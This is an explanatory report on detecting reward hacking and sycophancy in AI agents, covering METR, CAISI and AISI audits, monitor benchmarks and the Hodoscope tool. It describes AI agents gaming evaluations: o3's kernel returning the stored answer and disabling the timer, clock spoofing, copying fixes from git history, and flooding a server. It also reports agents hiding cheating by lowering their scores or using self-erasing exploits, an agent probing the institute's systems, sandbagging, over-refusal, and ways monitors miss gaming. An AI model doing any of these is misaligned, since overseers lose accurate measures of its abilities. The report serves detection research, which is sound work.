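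The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change, so user feedback probably contributed, but this is uncertain. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

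Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the model:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI did not have one |

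The only warning came from the expert testers, and it was vague. Some were concerned about the model's changed tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, a risk OpenAI had discussed for some time. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

The user trial could not have provided an independent check, because it measured success partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also been used as a reward signal in training. A model that has learned to please users will do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased. The expert testers instead judged whether the model followed OpenAI's published guidelines, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

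OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the release, from early usage and other signals, including user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Sycophancy was fairly easy to recognise once enough people were looking, because it was visible in the text of the replies, whereas the falsehood in a report of a successful booking would not have been.

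OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good.

### Later findings on sycophancy

Researchers have since studied sycophancy more than other ways of winning approval, partly because it is easier to measure. They can ask a model a question with a known answer, have the user state a wrong belief, and see whether the model agrees.

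Shapira and colleagues used this approach to test whether reward models favour agreement. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses got a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. They then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Whether more optimisation is harmful therefore depends on what the reward favours.

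They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic, but have not tested it in training. In the example of the 40 failed tasks, the same formula gives a penalty of 1, which cancels the whole reward for a polished failure. But the developer would need a way to recognise polished failures to apply it, and if they had one, the overseer would not be approving those failures. The penalty is more practical for sycophancy, because an automated judge can often tell whether a reply agrees with the user.

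Other evidence suggests that approval is not the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of small open models on three benchmarks at each stage of training. Before preference training, supervised fine-tuning on example responses had already brought the models to at least 92% of their final sycophancy score. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

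These results are compatible with the selection that Shapira and colleagues describe. In all three families, the responses marked as preferred scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones, on a measure taken from the models' internal activity. But one of the models already sided with the user on 91.8% of opinion questions before preference training, which left little variation for selection to act on and little room for an increase. The two studies also used different models and training methods.

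The origin of sycophancy remains disputed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early finding of sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text did not replicate on OpenAI's models of the same kind. It also cites evidence that preference data favors responses that protect a user's self-image.

None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent learns to make failed work look finished, so Yang and colleagues' findings don't contradict Wen and colleagues' programming result. But the findings do mean that an overseer can't assume a model is free of sycophancy just because it never trained on human ratings. People's approval may still have influenced such a model indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that their models learned to imitate example responses, many of which were written by larger commercial models that had gone through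 preference training.

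## Implausible scores and close reading of traces by experts

Evaluators, who test what agents can do, are better placed to catch gaming than most raters and users because they usually know what an honest solution looks like and they keep the traces. They also have a strong reason to look, because gaming makes an agent seem more capable than it is. The cases they find are real gaming, unlike the planted errors in most studies of overseers. But the share of gamed runs that evaluators catch is unknown, because nobody has a complete list of those runs.

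METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, describes how METR searched its own tests for cheating. It had tried them on people and AI agents to make the tasks hard to cheat on, but newer agents were getting impossibly high scores. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's o3.

### From one impossible score to every run

METR used two sets of tasks. HCAST covers areas such as cybersecurity and software engineering, and many of its tasks are simply pass or fail. RE-Bench has harder problems from AI research, such as making a program run as fast as possible, and a better solution earns a higher score. On RE-Bench, METR could therefore start from the scores:

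1. Pick out the runs with anomalously high scores.
2. Read those runs by hand to see whether the agent cheated or really did that well.
3. If it cheated, read every run of the agent on that task, whatever the score.

The first two steps found gaming in three groups of related tasks. The third step found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed. An agent that tries to tamper with the scoring program but makes a mistake gets an ordinary or poor score, so the run doesn't stand out.

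The procedure still depends on at least one attempt scoring extremely well. If every attempt on a task fails or gains only a little, the evaluators never reach the third step. They also need some idea of what honest work can achieve. If the best human expert gets a program down to 2 seconds, a time of 1.8 seconds could well be a real improvement, but a time close to zero would be suspicious.

One of METR's examples had an implausible time. o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, to compute running totals, so that the list 3, 1, 4 becomes 3, 4, 8. The scoring program computed the correct answer itself, ran o3's kernel, compared the two results and measured the time.

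o3's kernel searched the computer's record of the functions running at that moment, found the answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the graphics processor to finish. The result was therefore correct, and the kernel seemed to take almost no time.

The speed was the first sign that something was wrong, because a real kernel has to read the list and add it up. After that, a reader had little to work out, because o3 had explained the trick in a comment in the code: "if we can see the pre-computed reference tensor we simply return it". (A tensor is an array of numbers.)

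According to the same comment, the function runs a real kernel whenever it can't find the stored answer. A test on fresh lists, which would expose a function that only looked up memorised answers, would therefore have produced correct totals. An overseer would have had to time the kernel independently or read the code to notice the problem.

METR found that o3 gamed 0.7% of its HCAST runs. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%, and o3 gamed every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because agents could read the whole scoring function, though the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and METR ran the agent with different supporting software. These percentages are for an early version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released version.

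*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, used a task in which the agent has to speed up a training script without changing the trained model it produces. An obvious way to cheat is to copy the finished model and skip the training. o3 cheated in all 10 runs, according to an AI judge. Telling it not to copy the model made no difference, but warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to 3 out of 10. With so few runs, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that the rate of gaming depends on the instructions as well as the agent.

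### When scores stop at 1

Looking for impossible scores does not work on HCAST, where no score can exceed 1. On a pass-or-fail task, an honest solution and a gamed one both get full marks, so an evaluator cannot use the scores to decide which one to read.

For these tasks, METR had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the runs and report suspected cheating. METR asked it to point to the relevant step and estimate the probability that the agent had cheated on purpose. Both methods raised many false alarms, so METR used them only to choose runs for its staff to read.

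### Estimating how many cases both methods missed

METR compared the two methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). For this comparison it did not read the lower-scoring runs of affected tasks. The methods found five real cases between them:

| | Monitor found it | Monitor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| High score pointed to it | 2 | 1 |
| Score did not point to it | 2 | Unknown |

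METR concluded from the mismatch that it might have missed a lot of gaming. It did not estimate how much, but its counts allow a rough calculation by a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. High scores pointed to 2 of the 4 cases the monitor found, or half. If they pointed to half of all cases, and they pointed to 3, then there were 6 cases in total:

3 × 4 / 2 = 6.

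Since METR found five cases, this would mean that one case was missed by both methods. The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap between the methods. If each method had found the same number of cases but they had shared only one, the estimate would have been 12.

It also assumes that a case missed by one method is no harder than average for the other to find, which is unlikely. Suppose there are 20 gamed runs, 10 blatant and 10 subtle. Each method finds 80% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so it finds 9 on average. About 6.5 of these are the same for both methods, because both find mostly blatant cases. The formula then gives 9 × 9 / 6.5, or about 12, when the true number is 20.

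METR's two methods probably shared blind spots, since a gamed run with an unremarkable score and no mention of a trick could easily get past both. METR's reviewers also confirmed the cases from both methods, so any hack they mistook for honest work is missing from every number in the calculation. The true total is therefore more likely above six than below.

### Telling a clever optimisation from a hack

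A flagged run is easy to read when the agent describes its strategy, as o3 did in its kernel. Otherwise, METR says, the reader may need to know the task well and read the code carefully.

An agent might speed up a program by storing the result of a slow calculation and reusing it when the same input recurs. This is a standard and useful technique if the program will often receive the same inputs in normal use, but it is a hack if inputs repeat only because the scoring program runs each test several times. The code can be identical in both cases, so a reader has to know what the task was meant to represent.

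METR had trouble classifying some cases even though it ran the tests itself. One task allowed agents to use only a small set of operations to build a language model. Agents often used forbidden operations, and the scoring program didn't always detect them. METR could not tell whether the agents were cheating or had forgotten the rule, so it left the task out of its count. In another task, agents often tried to read the answers to programming problems from a file, although no such answers existed. METR counted this as gaming because the agents might have learned the habit by cheating in training. Both decisions are reasonable, but different ones would have changed the measured rates of gaming.

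Sometimes the trace doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the agent gamed the specification. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), people rated how hard artificial examples of gaming were to identify. The scale had a separate option for hacks that a reader could detect only with information from outside the trace.

Reviewers agree more on whether an agent took a shortcut than on what kind it was. In *hacktrace* (2026), a person judged 305 coding runs without seeing the existing labels. The person agreed with the label on whether the agent had taken a shortcut in 97% of runs, but on the exact kind in only 78.5%. Five of the nine disagreements about whether there was a shortcut concerned edits to a test file, which the person did not count as shortcuts. In two others, an AI judge had flagged a program that always gave the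 same output, but that output was correct for every possible input. These numbers compare one person, who had help from an AI model, with labels that came largely from another AI model, so they don't measure how often two experts would agree.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) does compare two people. They labelled 120 items independently, some for whether a response was a hack and others for whether a text revealed one, and agreed on 111 of them (92.5%). Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa,

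κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Here c was about 0.5, which gives a kappa of 0.85. But kappa fell to 0.33 and 0.44 in the two hardest groups, both made up of models' chains of thought. A high overall figure can therefore hide a lot of disagreement about the difficult cases, for which an evaluator most needs an expert.

### Searches by the US and UK institutes

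In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman described how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, searched its old test records for cheating. CAISI had too many traces to read by hand. According to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, several AI reviewers rated each trace, and CAISI averaged their confidence that the agent had cheated. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported.

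| Test | What the agent did | Runs that succeeded this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Looked up answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Found a later version of the code, with the repair in it | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks through a known weakness) | Produced the required effect without using the weakness | 4.8% |

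These rates are averages over several models, and CAISI gives them as lower bounds. The 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified comes from runs on five of the 498 tasks (1%) by OpenAI's o4-mini, and the other four models had no such runs.

In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o had to use a particular flaw to send a server into an endless loop. Instead, the agent flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. The scoring program checked only whether the server was responding, so it gave the same result as it would for an honest solution. Only someone who read the trace and knew which flaw the agent was supposed to use would have recognised the difference.

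Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. For instance, some agents edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which achieved nothing because the scoring program restores those files before it grades the work. METR's rates include failed attempts, so they are not comparable with CAISI's.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that reading a few runs may miss infrequent gaming. If 0.2% of runs contain successful gaming, someone who reads 100 random runs has about an 82% chance of seeing none.

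CAISI's AI reviewers made fewer mistakes once they had the intended solution to each task, which suggests they had lacked the same knowledge METR's human readers needed. At first, CAISI deliberately had the reviewers flag too much. For example, it might have them flag every successful solution that differed from the expected one and leave people to sort out the results. This reduces the risk of missing a hack, but it would also flag every original solution, such as the ten-dimensional quantum design that Mario Krenn spent several days checking.

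Clearer rules also reduced false alarms. CAISI had told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up additional information about the weakness, although it thought it reasonable for them to download the program's source code, as human researchers often do. A reviewer who applied the original rule literally would have reported honest work as cheating. CAISI's *Background* explains that, for the purpose of a test, it matters whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, not whether the model knew that it did. Reviewers therefore don't have to guess at motives, but this standard only works if the evaluator has decided what it intends.

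In October 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an analysis of 6,390 traces from nine models, each of which had attempted each of 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Many traces were more than 10,000 words long, and at that length one person would need about two years to read them all full-time. AISI's staff read only a sample of failed runs from ten tasks, then used computer searches and an AI model to check how common the problems they had noticed were.

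The main problem was refusal rather than gaming. One model called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts, mostly to say that it could not comply. It never engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so its score was a poor measure of its ability. This shows that reading traces can reveal problems that a pass rate does not. But successful gaming is scored as a pass, so the staff could not have found it by reading only failures.

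AISI later looked for gaming directly by using an AI monitor to search traces from its cybersecurity tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI tested five models, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

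One attempt was discovered because it set off a security alarm. AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The agent's score would not have revealed this, since it never solved the task.

AISI also reads traces by hand for all the capability results it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, none of those results involved undetected cheating. This is useful evidence that blatant gaming has not inflated the results, but much weaker evidence about subtle gaming, because AISI would report the same thing if its reviewers had failed to recognise some cases.

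### How reviewers' decisions affect the results

METR often summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the agent succeeds half the time. When reviewers find an unambiguous hack in an apparently successful run, METR normally counts the run as a failure.

In November 2025, counting hacks as successes made only a modest difference to METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, raising it from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

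Seven months later it made a very large difference. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had tried to expose a task's hidden tests, than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

| How METR treats the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
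| Counts them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

An agent's measured success rate depends on how evaluators count hacks. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three successful hacks. Its success rate is 40% if the hacks count as failures, 57% if they are left out and 70% if they count as successes. None of these rates is clearly right, because an agent that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving out the hacks seems fairest, although it left METR with no data on several of its long tasks.

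METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's ability. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. Close reading of the traces had revealed enough gaming to show that the headline number was unreliable, but METR could not use it to produce a more reliable one.

### What a fall in detected cases would mean

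In 2025, METR found most gaming easy to recognise once someone looked at the run. Agents described what they were doing, and their programs usually failed in obvious ways. But METR warned that it might eventually stop trusting its reading of suspicious runs, because more capable agents will produce work that is harder to judge. It also worried that developers who punish an agent whenever a monitor catches it cheating could teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR thought it safer to use each detected case to fix the scoring program.

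METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents often cheated on the hardest tasks in "flagrant and elaborate ways that we believe humans would not consider," according to the report as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). A reviewer who looks only for tricks that a person might try could therefore miss some of them. METR's earlier experience with people doing its tasks would not have helped much either, because METR knew of only one person who had cheated in the way models do, even though people could earn more by scoring well.

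80,000 Hours also describes an agent that obtained the answer key and then deliberately made its answer worse, because it reasoned that a perfect score might reveal the cheating. This defeats the first step of METR's 2025 procedure, which is to look for scores that are too good. The third step would still lead a reviewer to the run, but only if another run of the same task had already looked suspicious. Anthropic found another case, in which a model tricked the program that checked its solution and designed the exploit to erase itself afterwards. Someone who inspected only the remaining files would not have seen the exploit.

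Agents are not yet very good at stealth. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the Frontier Risk Report's findings, notes that agents did much worse on challenges that required stealth than on work where they could easily check their progress. This may be one reason why experts still find so many cases, though it gives little reassurance about the cases they miss.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the model's overt cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous behaviour. METR might become more worried if future models showed much less cheating, since the models could have learned to avoid detection.

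When nobody knows what share of gaming reviewers catch, a fall in detected cases could mean that the agent games less or that reviewers miss more. Suppose an agent games 100 of its 1,000 runs and reviewers catch 80 of them. In the next version's 1,000 runs, they catch only 20. If reviewers still catch 80% of cases, the new version gamed 25 runs. If they now catch only 20%, it gamed 100, as before. Reviewers cannot determine which explanation is right by reading the 20 confirmed cases more closely.

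## AI monitors that choose which runs people read

METR and CAISI used AI models to pick out suspicious runs for people to read. Such a model, called a monitor, scores every run for how likely it is to contain gaming, and people read only the runs with high scores. This saves people a great deal of reading, but they never see gaming in runs that the monitor scores low.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

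A monitor might score runs from 0 to 10. The team then sets an alarm threshold and reads every run that scores at or above it. Suppose three gamed runs score 9, 6 and 2, and four honest runs score 7, 3, 1 and 1.

| Threshold | Gamed runs flagged | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

A monitor's catch rate is the share of gamed runs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest runs it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a run tends to raise both rates.

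Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen gamed run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. The example has 12 possible pairs of one gamed and one honest run, and the gamed run scores higher in 9 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

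AUROC is useful for comparing monitors, but it includes thresholds that no team would use. A team with time to read one run in twenty needs the catch rate at a threshold that flags about that many. AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare gaming is, which greatly affects the share of flagged runs that are false alarms.

### When gaming is rare

METR found that o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on the HCAST tasks. Suppose a team has 10,000 runs gamed at that rate, and a monitor that catches 80% of gamed runs (an assumed figure) and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The monitor flags 56 of the 70 gamed runs and about 497 of the 9,930 honest ones. The team has about 550 runs to read, and only about one in ten contains gaming.

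If it takes 20 minutes to read a run properly, one person needs about 184 hours, or more than four working weeks, to read every run the monitor flags. That is 3.3 hours for each real case. Reading runs at random would take almost 48 hours per case, so with the monitor a reader finds about 14 times as many cases in the same time. However, nobody reads the 14 gamed runs that the monitor misses.

Reducing false alarms would save reviewers more time than catching more gaming. If the monitor caught all 70 gamed runs, 12% of the flagged runs would contain gaming instead of 10%. If it still caught 56 but its false-alarm rate fell to 1%, 36% of the flagged runs would contain gaming, and the team would have about 155 runs to read.

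A reviewer who finds no gaming in nine of every ten flagged runs may also start to miss it in the tenth. Similarly, the students in the experiment by Epping and colleagues often missed rare cancerous cells.

The share of flagged runs that contain gaming depends heavily on how often the agent games. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open AI model, describes an audit that confirmed gaming in four of 4,352 runs (0.09%). Rogero cites a much higher rate, about 80%, for Claude Opus 4.6 on MirrorCode. The table shows how the same monitor would perform on 10,000 runs at each rate.

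| Share of runs with gaming | Where a rate like this occurred | Runs flagged | Share of flagged runs with gaming | Gamed runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | The *Occamy-1.0* audit | 507 | 1.5% | 2 |
| 0.7% | o3 on HCAST | 553 | 10% | 14 |
| 30% | o3 on RE-Bench | 2,750 | 87% | 600 |
| 80% | Claude Opus 4.6 on MirrorCode | 6,500 | 98% | 1,600 |

At the highest rate, using a monitor to choose runs helps little because nearly every run contains gaming, and the team would do better to repair the task. At the lowest rate, reviewers would read nearly 70 runs for each real case. However, all four gamed runs in the *Occamy-1.0* audit came from repeated attempts at a single task, so a reviewer who found one and then read every run of that task, as METR does, would have found the other three quickly.

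### How METR made a test for monitors

To measure a monitor's catch rate, researchers need runs whose correct labels they already know. In October 2025, METR published MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of 10,919 labelled runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. Contractors and METR staff read 2,690 of them and judged 1,014 to be honest and 1,676 to contain some behaviour that could distort a test result. METR presumes that the other 8,229 are honest but estimates that about 6% of them, or nearly 500, are mislabelled.

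These errors would distort any test that used the unread runs, because the test would count a correct flag on a mislabelled run as a false alarm. METR therefore tested monitors only on the runs that people had read.

Relatively few of the 1,676 runs are cases of gaming. In 1,505 of them, METR had instructed a model to misbehave, mostly by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Only 103 runs show an agent bypassing or ignoring a task's constraints unprompted. METR found these by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "hack" and "fast path", and using AI models to classify some runs. A person then confirmed every case. The collection lacks any gaming that all of these searches missed, so monitors may catch a larger share of the gaming in MALT than of gaming in general.

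METR's monitors read each trace in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every chunk as a reminder of the task, and give a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. The best one, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96 for gaming. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, roughly what METR's staff can handle during an evaluation, its best monitor caught 87% of gamed runs. This is a little better than the assumed 80%, and would mean catching about 61 of the 70 gamed runs in the example.

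Some of the misses were basic. In one run, an agent told to make a program faster replaced the computer's clock function so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code described this as a trick to "shrink the notion of time seen by the scorer". The monitor, o4-mini, output a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had made valid improvements without "mocking timers". A reviewer who relied on that explanation would have had no reason to open the run.

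METR also found that monitors rarely used scores between 0 and 10, which makes it hard to adjust how many runs people read. If nearly every run scores either 0 or 10, lowering the threshold from 8 to 5 flags few additional runs.

The false-alarm rate in ordinary use may be higher than 5%, because METR's main test compared gaming only with entirely honest runs. When METR added runs with other odd behaviour, such as sandbagging, the monitors flagged many of those as gaming too. METR thinks a more specific prompt could reduce these false alarms.

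### Weaker results on long runs and less visible gaming

*RH-Detect* tests whether a monitor that does well on one collection of examples also does well on others. Six AI models, given the same instructions, judged 5,021 responses from six collections, including MALT. The best AUROC was 0.962, but results varied a lot between collections.

The four strongest of the models that completed the test were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two collections of long runs in which agents use tools, and their catch rates were about 25 to 28 points lower. The best monitor's AUROC was 0.878 on those two collections and 0.978 on the rest. The lower figure is more relevant to overseeing agents, since most of the other examples are short answers to a single prompt.

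Length may not be the only reason, because the collections also differ in their tasks, the kinds of gaming they contain and how they were labelled. The part of *RH-Detect* taken from MALT also counts sabotage as gaming. Going by METR's counts, more than half of that part's 286 positive examples must be runs in which METR had told a model to sabotage its task and avoid getting caught. Such sabotage may be harder for monitors to recognise than an agent storing test answers in its code.

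The monitors' accuracy also depended on the type of gaming. The four strongest models recognised 98% to 100% of the examples in which a model altered the code that computes its reward. Their accuracy was lowest, between 54% and 72%, when the agent had interfered with the surrounding system, for instance by changing a time limit so that a test would pass. There were at most 43 of these examples, so the exact figures are uncertain.

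Each monitor also needs its own threshold. At a threshold of 50 out of 100, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, and GPT-5 Nano had a rate of 35.3%. On the 10,000 runs from the earlier example, those rates would produce about 220 and about 3,500 false alarms. GPT-5 Nano tended to give everything a high score, so a higher threshold would help, but its AUROC of 0.817 shows it was also worse at telling gamed responses from honest ones.

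*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that a monitor's detection rate can differ greatly between types of gaming. In a coding task where models could game the score by overwriting the tests, three monitors caught between 67% and 87% of cases, with false-alarm rates of about 4% to 5%. In a medical task, models gamed the score by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Qwen3 235B, the monitor that caught 67% of the overwritten tests, caught only 14% of the wrong diagnoses, at a false-alarm rate of about 3%. An overwritten test is visible in the code, but detecting a plausible wrong diagnosis requires information about the correct one.

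Many current agents also produce much longer runs than those in *RH-Detect*, which excludes anything over 32,000 tokens. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 169 gamed runs by agents doing machine-learning research. The typical run was over a million characters long and had 264 commands, only one of which was part of the gaming. The monitors had to name the exact commands involved in the gaming. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of them on average, and 70% of the commands it named were correct.

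This test shows how much monitors can help the person who reads a flagged run. If a monitor points to the right command, the reader can go straight to it, but if it points to the wrong one, the reader may have to search the other 263 commands or may decide that the flag was a false alarm. Every run in the test contained gaming, so the results don't show how often monitors would flag an honest run.

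Most of the gaming in these runs was artificial. The agents rarely gamed a task when their instructions prohibited it, so Li and colleagues had an AI model insert gamed commands into 128 honest runs and change the later outputs to match. The other 41 runs contained natural gaming that an AI model found and people then confirmed. As with MALT, the sample excludes any natural gaming that the model's search missed.

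### Why monitors miss new tricks

A monitor relies on its instructions and its underlying model's training, which may not cover a trick that nobody has described before. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested this with a small office task in which an agent must match four orders with their delivery records. The agent's visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete.

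The agent can raise this score without doing the work by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without evidence. Honest mistakes can also inflate the score. An agent that records two wrong quantities in good faith and marks everything complete gets a full score for half-correct work, and a monitor should not flag it for gaming. Gaming is hard to distinguish from error, but a monitor that flags every inflated score will overwhelm reviewers with ordinary failures.

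Kezendirane ran an agent 60 times and compared several monitors on the results.

| Monitor | Runs with gaming flagged | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told which two tricks to look for | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to judge by the effect on the score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to judge by the effect on the score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
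| A fixed program with one rule for each trick | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the instructions for the small Llama model reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Gemini separated gaming from honest failure better, though 14 gamed runs are too few to say by how much. Neither did as well as the fixed program, which suggests that AI monitors are most useful for tricks that nobody has written a rule for.

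Gemini failed to detect that kind of trick. Kezendirane scripted runs in which the agent added extra orders to the list and completed those. For example, an agent that completes two of the four required orders scores 50%, but if it adds two easy orders and completes them as well, it scores four out of six, or 67%. None of Gemini's instructions mentioned this trick. Gemini flagged none of the first 5 runs that used it and none of 25 more, even when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress.

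In 16 of its first 20 judgements, Gemini accurately described the extra orders in its explanation but treated the run as an unfinished task. A person who read the explanation might have seen the problem, but the low score meant that nobody would read it.

The small Llama model flagged all 25 of the later runs when it had the full trace, and none of 25 similar honest ones. But its explanations were wrong every time. In the first set, for instance, it often claimed that the agent had removed orders from the list. A reviewer who looked for removed orders in such a run would find none, and could easily dismiss a correct alarm.

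*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes how some agents on the SWE-bench test used the command "git log" to look through a project's history, where they found the finished repair and copied it. When the researchers showed one of these commands to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the command "a routine investigation step". When they added a description of the exploit, the same model recognised the problem immediately. This was a single example, and the model saw only the command, which programmers use all the time for good reasons. But it shows that a capable monitor can miss an exploit that it would recognise from a description.

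An agent's justification can also keep a monitor from flagging gaming. In earlier work, Hodoscope's developers had noticed that this often happened when the justification was sophisticated. In one of their examples, an agent added special code to a program to pass a test and said that this kept the program consistent with "historical tests", which did not exist. A monitor that reads only the trace may have no way to check such a claim. The developers suspect that agents and monitors find the same arguments convincing because they were trained similarly. A person may be harder to persuade, but may never see a run that the monitor didn't flag.

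### How Hodoscope finds unusual behaviour

Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope to find gaming that nobody has described yet. It looks for actions that are much more common in one group of runs than in others, and leaves a person to judge whether they are suspicious and what they mean. The groups might be different models on the same test, or the same model on different tests. This relies on the observation that gaming is often uneven, since a loophole may exist in only one test or be found by only one model.

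Hodoscope works in four steps:

1. **Summarise.** It splits each run into single actions, and an AI model describes each one in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summary leaves out file names and other details of the project, so reading a few lines of code gets nearly the same description in any project.
2. **Embed.** A second model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called t-SNE then places the actions on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
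3. **Compare.** For each group, Hodoscope estimates how densely its actions cover each part of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
4. **Show.** It colours the map red where a group has more actions than the others, and a person clicks on points there to read the original actions.

The comparison in the third step uses the formula

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ f_g′(p),

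where p is a point on the map, f_g(p) is the density of group g at that point, K is the number of groups, and the sum covers every group g′ other than g. Suppose there are three models, and at one point their densities are 0.30, 0.04 and 0.02. For the first model, Δ is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, so the area appears red on its map. If all three had a density of 0.30, Δ would be 0 and nothing would stand out, even if every action there was gaming.

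A person who prefers a list to a map can have Hodoscope rank a group's actions. It starts with the action in the most distinctive area, and each time adds the one with the highest value of

score(i) = w(Δ_g(xᵢ)) × min ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,

where xᵢ is the action's position on the map, w is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with Δ, and the second factor is the distance to the nearest action already on the list. Suppose one candidate has a weight of 1 but lies only 0.1 away from an action on the list, while another has a weight of 0.5 and lies 2 away. Their scores are 0.1 and 1, so the second one comes next. This keeps the reader from having to look at twenty nearly identical actions before they see anything else.

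### What it found

Hodoscope's developers used it to find a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite code that the test's makers removed from a project. The makers had left the original code in the project's history, where an agent could copy it. A cluster of commands that searched the history stood out on the map for one model, MiniMax-M2.5. The developers reported the flaw, and five models' scores fell after the makers fixed it.

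| Model | Score before the repair | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

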